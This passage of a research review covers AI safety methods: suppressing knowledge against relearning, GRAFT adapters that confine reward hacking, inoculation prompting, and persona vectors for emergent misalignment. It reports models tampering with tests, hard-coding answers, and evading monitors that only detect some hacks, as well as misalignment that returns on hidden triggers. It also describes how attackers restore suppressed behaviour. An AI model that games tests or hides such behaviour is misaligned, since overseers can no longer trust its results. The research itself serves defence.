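where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights, N for random noise, β for the size of the noise and α for the amount of damage. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from scratch. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but also took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as resistant as a filtered model for 60% to 80% of the compute, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

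The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, an existing commercial model. When Lee and colleagues used it to remove WMDP knowledge, the model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

Distillation may also be less reliable for dispositions than for knowledge. A fresh model might inherit an unwanted disposition from its teacher even if no single one of the teacher's answers shows it, as happened in the preference training that Blank and colleagues studied.

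### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on the resistance that filtering gives by adding documents containing false biology to the training data, but they found no compelling benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they familiarized the models with the style of the test.

Glarou and Jaggi had more success with DETER, which combines filtering with gradient ascent. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one gradient ascent step, which raised the loss on the most medical part of the removed text. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but DETER hardly reduced general ability, possibly because ordinary training continued between the ascent steps. The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model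 needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size, as a multiple of the number needed with document filtering alone.

| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The trend is encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for the largest model and pretrained each model only once. But even the largest DETER model caught up after fine-tuning on only about 0.01% as many tokens as it saw in pretraining. This may be partly because the unfiltered models learned medicine from web pages, while the attack used research articles. Some of the early improvement could come from learning the style of those articles rather than much new medicine.

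Results on medical exam questions were also more mixed. The DETER models scored lower than the document-filtered models throughout the attack, but by the end they scored no lower than the token-filtered models. DETER and token filtering could be combined, but Glarou and Jaggi have not yet tried this.

If a model is harder to teach than one that simply lacks the knowledge, something in its weights must be impeding learning. Glarou and Jaggi don't identify what that is. If it is a compact mechanism, an attacker might remove it directly, as Łucki and colleagues did when they pruned the mechanism that hid knowledge in unlearned models. Glarou and Jaggi tested only fine-tuning, not direct removal. Even if an attacker removed the obstacle, the model would still have been trained on filtered data, so DETER's worst case should be much better than that of unlearning alone.

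### Could a capable model work out what is missing?

Deleting text or weights removes what a model learned directly, but the model may still be able to infer some of it from what remains. Ghosal and colleagues found that, for some facts that appeared in only one Wikipedia article, a model retrained without that article still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Switching off the article's neurons did not remove these facts either. The model could apparently infer them from general knowledge or similar articles.

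Cloud and colleagues see a broader version of the problem in biology, where ordinary knowledge includes much of what someone would need to build a weapon. A narrow filter might leave enough for a model to infer the rest, while a broad one would make the model useless for biology. They hope routing can remove a more limited set of abilities, but accept that removing one may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues also say that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily.

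How much deleted knowledge a model can infer should depend on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary fact, such as the year the World Health Organization began, or the result of an experiment that could have turned out either way. A model can suggest likely results, but someone still has to run the experiment. But if a procedure follows from textbook principles, a model that knows the principles might reconstruct it. Deletion should therefore work best for arbitrary details and worst for anything a competent expert could work out.

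The existing experiments can't show how large this problem is. The largest model tested has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues, who trained it, did not teach it to follow instructions, and they say it is weaker than other open models of its size. Current frontier models can reason at length and check their work with code, which gives them far more opportunity to fill gaps. The larger GRAM models predicted text on deleted subjects better than the smaller ones, but that could come from a better grasp of scientific English.

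A direct test of whether a model can re-derive missing knowledge would give a capable filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same questions on the missing subject, with plenty of time to reason and no access to search. If extra reasoning closed the gap on questions whose answers follow from general principles, but not on questions about arbitrary facts, the filtered model would be re-deriving what it had never learned. None of these experiments ran such a test. They measured how much training it takes to restore deleted knowledge, but a model that can work out the knowledge by reasoning may not need that training.

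## Is a bad habit better confined to parameters or to prompts?

Training often teaches a model a bad habit along with a useful skill. For example, a model that learns to program by trying to pass tests may also learn to tamper with the tests. Developers rarely find every example of the habit, and discarding them all would waste much of what they teach about programming. Developers can instead let the model learn the habit but try to confine it to extra parameters, which they delete after training, or to a special prompt, which they stop using.

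### Two adapters and a monitor

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developer did not intend. Developers can run a monitor that flags hacks and subtract a penalty from the reward for each flagged attempt, but monitors miss some kinds of hack. Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average and two hacks each earn 1, but the monitor detects only one of the hacks. A penalty of 2 lowers the detected hack's reward to −1. The undetected hack then has the highest reward, so training pushes the model towards it.

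Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor without changing the reward. Their method, gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), applies the gradient routing of Cloud and colleagues to a model that has already finished pretraining. They freeze the original weights and add two small adapters of equal size to every feed-forward layer, whose output becomes

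MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where x is the layer's input, MLP is the original layer, g_R is the "retain" adapter and g_F is the "forget" adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together add about 0.7%. The monitor's flags decide which adapter learns from each attempt:

| Attempt | Active adapters | Retain adapter learns | Forget adapter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both | No | Yes, at double strength |
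| Not flagged | Both | Yes | Yes |
| From a separate task without hacks | Retain only | Yes | No |

The last row trains the model in the form the developer will release. When training ends, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

Doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter misses. Without it, training would reinforce flagged hacks only about half as strongly as unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. GRAFT also leaves flagged attempts out of the average against which training compares each attempt. Flagged attempts tend to earn high rewards, so including them would make honest attempts look worse than average and teach the retain adapter to avoid honest work.

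### What GRAFT removes

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a puzzle in which the model has to combine given integers, using each once, into an expression that equals a target. The model also returns the test that checks its answer, so it can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule about using each integer once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected every replaced test and nothing else. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts.

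Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test in most attempts. A penalty stopped this, but the model then removed the rule in about 26% of attempts, and larger and smaller penalties gave similar results. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought this model did not cheat. Ward and colleagues ranked the models trained by other methods using only what such a developer could see, and a penalized model that cheated 28% of the time came first.

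With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to 1.6%. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the resulting model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Two adapters trained without routing gave a similar gain, but the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one was deleted, so the spare capacity alone does not explain the drop in cheating.

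During GRAFT training, the model never developed a habit of cheating in ways the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward from a detected hack gains little by discovering another. The experiment therefore shows that deletion removed a habit the monitor detected, but it hardly tests whether deletion would remove one the monitor missed.

Their experiments with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, come closer to such a test. In one of six simple tasks, the model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor missed "indeed". Penalizing flagged hacks led the model to use "indeed" constantly. GRAFT left the least hacking of any method across the six tasks, although in some of them the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. It often helped even when the monitor flagged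 only a tenth of the hacks it could recognize. But these runs lacked a separate task without hacks, so the researchers trained the retain adapter on the same task with a penalty for flagged attempts, which means the method still used some of the penalty that routing was meant to replace.

Two mechanisms could explain the removal of undetected hacks. The forget adapter may already make all hacks likely, which leaves the retain adapter little to learn from them. Or updates from undetected hacks may strengthen features that the forget adapter already has, the absorption effect that Cloud and colleagues described. Ward and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and in their exploratory tests the updates did not divide between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found.

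The forget adapter learned something broader than one trick. With both adapters active, the puzzle-trained model cheated in 40% of attempts at a different programming task, compared with 12% for the starting model. Most often it wrote the expected test answers directly into its program, a trick the puzzle did not allow. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 10%. The transfer depended on the task's format and largely vanished in four of five variants with different prompts.

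The largest test used ordinary fine-tuning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the sessions with hacks. They then gave it 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked it to hack. The GRAFT model never hacked. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30% of the tasks, and training both adapters without routing raised this to about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as perfect filtering did. When the prompt didn't ask for hacks, most methods hacked fewer than 5% of the tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers also trained only one model per method.

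The filtered model never learned the habit from this data and hacked because of an instruction in the prompt, so GRAFT's zero does not mean that it eliminated hacking more thoroughly than filtering did. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring such an instruction may even be undesirable. They report no relearning test, which they would need to support a claim of elimination.

### Where GRAFT fails

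GRAFT cannot help if hacking keeps the model from learning the useful skill. In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, so it produced no correctly sorted lists for training to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest sorting more rewarding than hacking on more of the prompts.

Deletion can also remove useful abilities. Honest attempts update both adapters, so part of the skill ends up in the one the developer deletes. Training on the separate task limits this loss. When Ward and colleagues left out that training, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of the six small experiments, though performance hardly changed in the number puzzle.

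Some undetected hacks remain because they have too little in common with the detected ones. In an addition task, the researchers swapped the words the monitor could detect with those it could not, and the GRAFT model then hacked about 60% of the time.

The researchers also chose simple rule-based monitors and tasks in which penalties were known to fail. On a version of the number puzzle in which only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting, which needs no extra parameters, did as well as GRAFT.

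### Asking for the habit during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

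The likely reason is that an instruction makes the trait less surprising. If a model gives probability p to the next token of a training example, the gradient on that token's score has size

1 − p

Suppose the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The gradient falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so training pushes the weights towards Spanish much less. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more probable, so the model still has to learn them.

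Two further experiments support this account. In the first, an instruction worked only if it described the trait, even when the wording was otherwise similar. In the second, Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then inoculated it against Spanish. A similar link between a character called Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

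Tan and colleagues also tested the method against emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, reward hacking and odd aesthetic tastes. In all three cases, an instruction describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant removed most of the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

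But the original experiments already showed that inoculation had not removed the trait. Tan and colleagues brought misalignment back in models trained on insecure code with related instructions, including the apparently harmless "You write secure code". They suggest that an inoculated model may learn to show the trait only in certain contexts, so they distinguish inoculation from unlearning.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

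*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) examined this problem in inoculation and in two more common remedies, mixing bad data with harmless data and training on harmless data afterwards. Each model answered a standard set of eight open-ended questions, first without and then with a cue that resembled the training data. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the bad data was insecure code.

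| Training | Model | Standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1% |

For the first three rows, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, though the questions had nothing to do with code. For the last row, the cue was a sentence about preparing material for a class. GPT-4o, given the same teaching examples, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with that cue.

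Diluting the bad data only slightly weakened the triggered behaviour. With the cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, and 22.3% when it made up 20%. On the standard questions, without the cue, it gave almost no misaligned answers at either level. On some questions, models trained on less insecure code gave more misaligned answers.

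The pattern also appeared when the good and bad data looked alike. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was on a road trip.

The evidence against later harmless training is weaker. After training on ten thousand harmless conversations, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time with the cue, though this was about ten times the rate without it. Most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. Some misalignment remained, but later training worked far better than mixing in this experiment.

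Inoculation left triggers that would be harder to guess. The researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same malicious-assistant instruction Tan and colleagues had used. Telling these models to be truth-seeking, or to be direct and honest, brought back misaligned answers. Those instructions did not do this to the original model or to models trained on secure code, so they had become triggers during the inoculated training.

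On a second dataset, inoculation made the habit rarer by default but stronger when triggered. The dataset contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, a model asked for its name in that format answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With that instruction removed, seven of the models gave that answer at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored, nine gave it almost every time. The researchers left the tenth out of this comparison because inoculation had failed. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in many answers.

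Results varied widely between copies trained in the same way. They also depended on the inoculation instruction. With a different instruction, only close variants of that instruction restored the persona.

### Do lower overall rates make up for hidden triggers?

All three remedies can still be worthwhile, as Dubiński and colleagues accept, because they usually reduce misalignment both with and without a cue. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. The diluted model is a large improvement on that.

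The size of the safety gain depends on how often users supply the cue. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 22.3% of prompts with the cue and 0.4% of prompts without it. If one prompt in 100 contains the cue, the overall rate is about 0.6%. If half the prompts contain it, as might happen in a programming assistant, the overall rate is about 11%. The developer may not know which situation applies, because choosing a test that includes the cue requires knowing what was wrong with the training data.

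Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning than these experiments suggest, because the model learns from its own answers instead of another model's. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers. Given the exact inoculation instruction, it then produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen3-32B's answers. Harmless and opposite variants of the instruction no longer triggered misaligned answers. But learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, so the benefit depends on the model.

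Production models also reason in writing before they answer. Including such reasoning in the training data reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's triggered rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer. This can account for only part of the drop, because training on just the final answers from the same source lowered the rate to 6.3%.

These results help explain Anthropic's 75% to 90% reduction, but that figure does not show whether triggers remained, because MacDiarmid and colleagues evaluated their models without the training instruction. They found a similar gap in another experiment. Safety training on chat removed misalignment from chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

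### Predicting which prompts will bring a trait back

It would be easier to test for hidden triggers if developers could predict them. Similar wording is an unreliable guide, since a prompt about writing secure code looks nothing like one about being evil. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the activations that prompts produce. For each prompt t, they computed

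similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

where h(q, t) is the activation just before the model starts its answer, μ is the average activation at the same point across the inoculated training examples, and cos is the cosine similarity.

The researchers used five kinds of bad advice to train inoculated versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the inoculation instruction. The researchers then ranked many prompts by how much misalignment each one caused. This ranking had a rank correlation with similarity of activations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Its correlation with similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate text model, was 0.67 and 0.51. When the suppressed trait was writing in capitals, activations predicted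 the triggers even better, while text similarity was slightly misleading.

A developer could use this method to screen a long list of prompts without generating and judging thousands of answers. It ranks only the prompts on the list and cannot search for an unknown trigger by itself. Kwon and colleagues measured only correlations. They did not change the activations to see whether the trait came back, so the similarity may accompany the trigger without causing the trait.

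### Can developers put the context out of reach?

Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of clean examples to do this. In the stratified version of the method, clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the model sees them repeatedly under varied prompts, so they account for a quarter of the training. The other examples keep the inoculation instruction. Across six pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, this substantially reduced how often the unwanted trait appeared under unrelated prompts, and the models kept more of the wanted trait.

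The trait still appears when someone asks for it. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of the inoculated examples with clean ones, the trait weakened roughly in proportion, so that replacing half of the examples left about half of the trait. They also trained models to show the trait only if the instruction came with a password, which a provider could block. Wrong passwords were much less effective than the right one at bringing out the trait, but Africa and Holmes found that variants of a password could bring it back.

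A more ambitious approach ties the trait to a new token that ordinary text cannot produce. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They first trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a quarantine mode, which the new token marks. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that token in the system prompt.

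Without the token, the finished model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model without that preparation. Adding the ordinary word "quarantine" to the prompt raised the rate to 51%, which cancelled the benefit. "Sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%. None of these words had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so these words' effect came from how that training generalized.

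The method was also hard to tune. It worked inconsistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and only partly in one with 550 billion. Increasing the invented documents beyond 300 million tokens eventually worsened the results, perhaps because the model learned more from the documents' examples of misbehaviour than from the statement that these examples belonged in quarantine. In the fine-tuning experiments, ordinary inoculation prompting suppressed risky advice better than this method did and reduced broader misalignment about as much.

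Africa and Holmes had more success with a smaller intervention. They froze the whole model and trained only the vectors for one new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without. They used this token as the entire inoculation prompt, mixed in clean examples, and left the token's vectors out of the released model. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English inoculation instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and 0.1% of the time after inoculation with the removable token.

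The two kinds of token may have leaked differently because of the English around them. The quarantine documents explained the token in ordinary words, and the fine-tuning prompts used it in sentences about an AI assistant, but Africa and Holmes used their token alone. They found that how a token is initialized and trained affects whether typed text can recover the trait. This is consistent with the explanation but does not isolate the effect of the surrounding English.

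Even this boundary was incomplete, since some typed prompts still brought the trait back on medical advice and aesthetic tastes, and the method failed against sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes also tested an attacker who could use the model's weights to search for a prompt that restored the trait. On sports advice, compared with the same search after stratified inoculation with the same clean examples, the search restored nearly as much misalignment in Gemma and about half as much in OLMo, but it failed in Qwen. They conclude that the method hides the behaviour in a region of inputs that users cannot normally reach.

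### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, use inoculation but supply the trait through weights. They train one adapter on data that shows only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the task. The frozen adapter already produces the trait, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They then release only the second adapter.

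The adapter method works even for traits that a prompt cannot produce, such as hate speech in a model that refuses to write it. In three tests where ordinary inoculation created unexpected triggers, the basic version of the method created none, and an automated search for harmful prompts found no new triggers. However, models kept less of the wanted trait, and variants that kept more of it also had more triggers. Across nine experiments, the uncertainty was too large to show how much the adapters improved on other methods.

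An adapter that is discarded after training can still act as a context on which the model's behaviour depends. When Riché and colleagues attached an adapter for an irrelevant trait during training and then removed it, the models showed less of both the wanted and the unwanted trait. The researchers suspect that the models had partly tied what they learned to the adapter's presence. An attacker who has only the released weights would have to reconstruct something similar to the adapter to bring the behaviour back, which is harder than writing a prompt.

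### Deleting an adapter and withholding a prompt

Africa and Holmes tested GRAFT and two kinds of inoculation on the same tasks. In one task, the unwanted habit was writing programs that contain the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The table shows how often each model did this with and without a prompt asking for it, and how often it wrote correct code.

| Model | Method | Habit when asked | Habit when not asked | Correct code |
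|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Stratified inoculation | 80% | 5% | 67% |
| Gemma | Removable token | 74% | 5% | 63% |
| Gemma | GRAFT | 2% | 2% | 32% |
| OLMo | Stratified inoculation | 81% | 6% | 60% |
| OLMo | Removable token | 10% | 6% | 56% |
| OLMo | GRAFT | 5% | 5% | 50% |

With GRAFT, asking for the habit made almost no difference, but Gemma also lost about half its correct code. The original Gemma hard-coded answers 97% of the time when asked, so GRAFT had suppressed something the model could do before this training, as well as what the training added. In Qwen, the GRAFT run failed outright, and the model wrote almost no correct code. Inoculation kept the skill more reliably and needed no change to the training procedure beyond the examples and prompts.

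Inoculation may be good enough for a developer who controls how people access the model. The developer can block a password, reject suspicious system prompts and monitor for the trait, but cannot foresee every harmless-looking trigger.

An open release removes these controls. A developer can delete an adapter before release, so people who download the model never receive its weights. With an inoculation prompt or token, the developer can stop supplying the prompt or remove the token's vectors, but the weights that learned to respond to it also carry the wanted skill and are released with the model. Anyone can then search for an input that produces a similar response.

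## Can a misaligned persona be controlled through a single direction?

Adapters and inoculation prompts have to be in place before the bad training starts. A direction in the activations could be more flexible because a developer can measure it, add it or subtract it at any time.

Researchers have tested this idea mainly on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code. Most of it disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone cannot explain it. A popular explanation is that models learn many personas, or kinds of character, during pretraining, and that this training strengthens a malicious one. If a single direction carried that persona, developers could control it much as they can control refusal.

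### One persona or several?

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of a set of models that had become misaligned on different datasets. The directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Soligo and colleagues took this as evidence that separate kinds of bad training converge on one direction, but Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that conclusion.

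In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for such directions in GPT-4o. They ranked the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed misalignment.

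The ten features had different effects. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas adding a satire feature produced factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and no model's behavior matched the effect of any one feature. A developer who subtracts only the toxic persona could therefore leave other kinds of misalignment in place.

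In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, and steering with 25 of them made an aligned model misaligned. The most effective feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn an assistant evil, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. The most effective features in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reached 35%, 25% and 16%. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice had produced rates of 17% to 35%. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never had any effect, so steering in general does not explain the result.

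Steering also reduced misalignment. In models trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate fell from 23% to 1.7% in Llama, from 21% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 28% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. In these three cases, Vetter and colleagues strengthened features that the bad training had weakened, such as one for statements about being an assistant. Subtracting a bad feature could also work, but the features that were best at causing misalignment did not reliably remove it. The top ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to realign models across all three kinds of advice. The reported rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each steering strength using the same eight questions they used to measure those rates.

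### A persona subspace found before the bad training

All these features came from comparisons with models that were already misaligned, so they might be a by-product of the bad training instead of something the training drew on. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this by extracting the directions from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B before the bad training.

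Nadaf ran the same written answer through the model twice. One system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other described the speaker as careful. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the speaker was supposed to be. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. The overlap between two domains with unit directions a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄ is

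overlap = ¼ × (sum of (aᵢ · bⱼ)² over all 16 pairs)

which is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random sets of four directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The average between domains was 0.51. The shared part had an overlap of only 0.18 with a similar subspace for writing style, so it was mostly not a matter of tone.

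Nadaf then intervened on this subspace in several ways. The table shows the share of misaligned answers for each intervention and, where available, for a control that used a random subspace or vector.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.7% → 27.5% |
| Added to the original model at run time | 0.0% → 45.4% | No effect |
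| Ablated at run time from a model already fine-tuned | Reduced by 36% | No reduction |
| Removed from the weight updates during fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | – |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the model can represent a reckless character before any bad training, and that fine-tuning uses this representation. Nadaf's model had already been through safety training, which might have created the subspace. But Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed similar directions through the pretraining of two open models, so at least some of these directions appear before safety training. They could not extract a direction for evil from the first checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, up to about 8 billion tokens.

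The other two rows matter more to a developer. Once the misalignment had formed, ablating the subspace removed only about a third of it, so either the model had other ways to express it or the ablation was too weak. Nadaf also tried to remove the subspace permanently by editing the weights that write to it, as abliteration does for refusal. The edited model became misaligned at the same injection strength as the unedited one. This is not very surprising, since the edit doesn't change the later layers that read the direction. But when Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what he found lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear.

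The ablation that produced the perfect result in the first row also completely stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, which it normally gave about 90% of the time. The experiment therefore did not separate the narrow behavior the model was trained on from its broad side effects. The ablation may have kept the model from representing any bad character, including a villain in a story. Nadaf accepts this possibility and did not test the model's general abilities. All the results come from one model, and the random subspace may have carried less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace did.

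### A direction that made another model worse

Li, Dai and colleagues make the case against a universal direction. They noticed that three of the usual datasets, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of people asking for advice, so they compared the directions in models trained on these datasets with those in models trained on data in other formats.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
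|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice, odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The high similarity that Soligo and colleagues reported appears again when both datasets are conversational, but mostly disappears when one is in code. Training on data written as code also caused about half as much misalignment as training on the same content written as advice.

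They then tested whether a direction found in one model worked on another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A developer who had found the direction in the insecure-code model and reused it on this one would have more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

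The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so ablating one should have barely changed the model's activation along the other and had no effect on misalignment. The increase suggests that the insecure-code direction also carried something that suppressed misalignment in the medical model. But the reported comparison didn't include ablating a random direction, so general damage to the model could explain the increase instead, and the result comes from only one pair of models.

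Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts, rather than being a switch to a general evil persona. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activation was from the average activation for the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They used the layer with the best correlation for each combination, but found the pattern across many layers. Models simply told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

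Their evidence does not rule out Nadaf's explanation, because a model may have one shared representation of a reckless speaker and still activate it more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. Nadaf also found very similar shifts in three misaligned models, but all three were trained on the medical, financial and sports advice datasets. His models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 2% to 5% of the time, no more often than those trained on the educational version, so they cannot show whether code training relies on the same subspace. The safest reading is that a direction transfers between similar datasets and that developers have to test it again on any others.

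### Monitoring and subtracting persona vectors

Developers can look for a trait's direction before a model goes wrong. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To find one, they ran a model with system prompts that called for the trait and others that called for its opposite, then took the difference between the model's mean activations in the two cases.

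A developer can monitor a model's activation along a persona vector, subtract the vector while the model runs, or use it during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning the trait it represents.

The best evidence for monitoring comes from the toxic persona in GPT-4o, whose activation revealed changes that the standard test missed. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Broad misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, when the test still found no misaligned answers. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored zero on the same test.

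This was an easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they compared each model before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning run. A longer and more varied run would change many other features too. In a partial test without prior knowledge, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone would then have had to recognize them, and the size of each feature's change would be a poor guide, since Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature had changed and how much misalignment it caused.

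Failing to find a persona vector is weak evidence that the model lacks the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method could not extract some vectors from an open model, but that a vector from a related fine-tuned version worked in their place.

### Preventative steering

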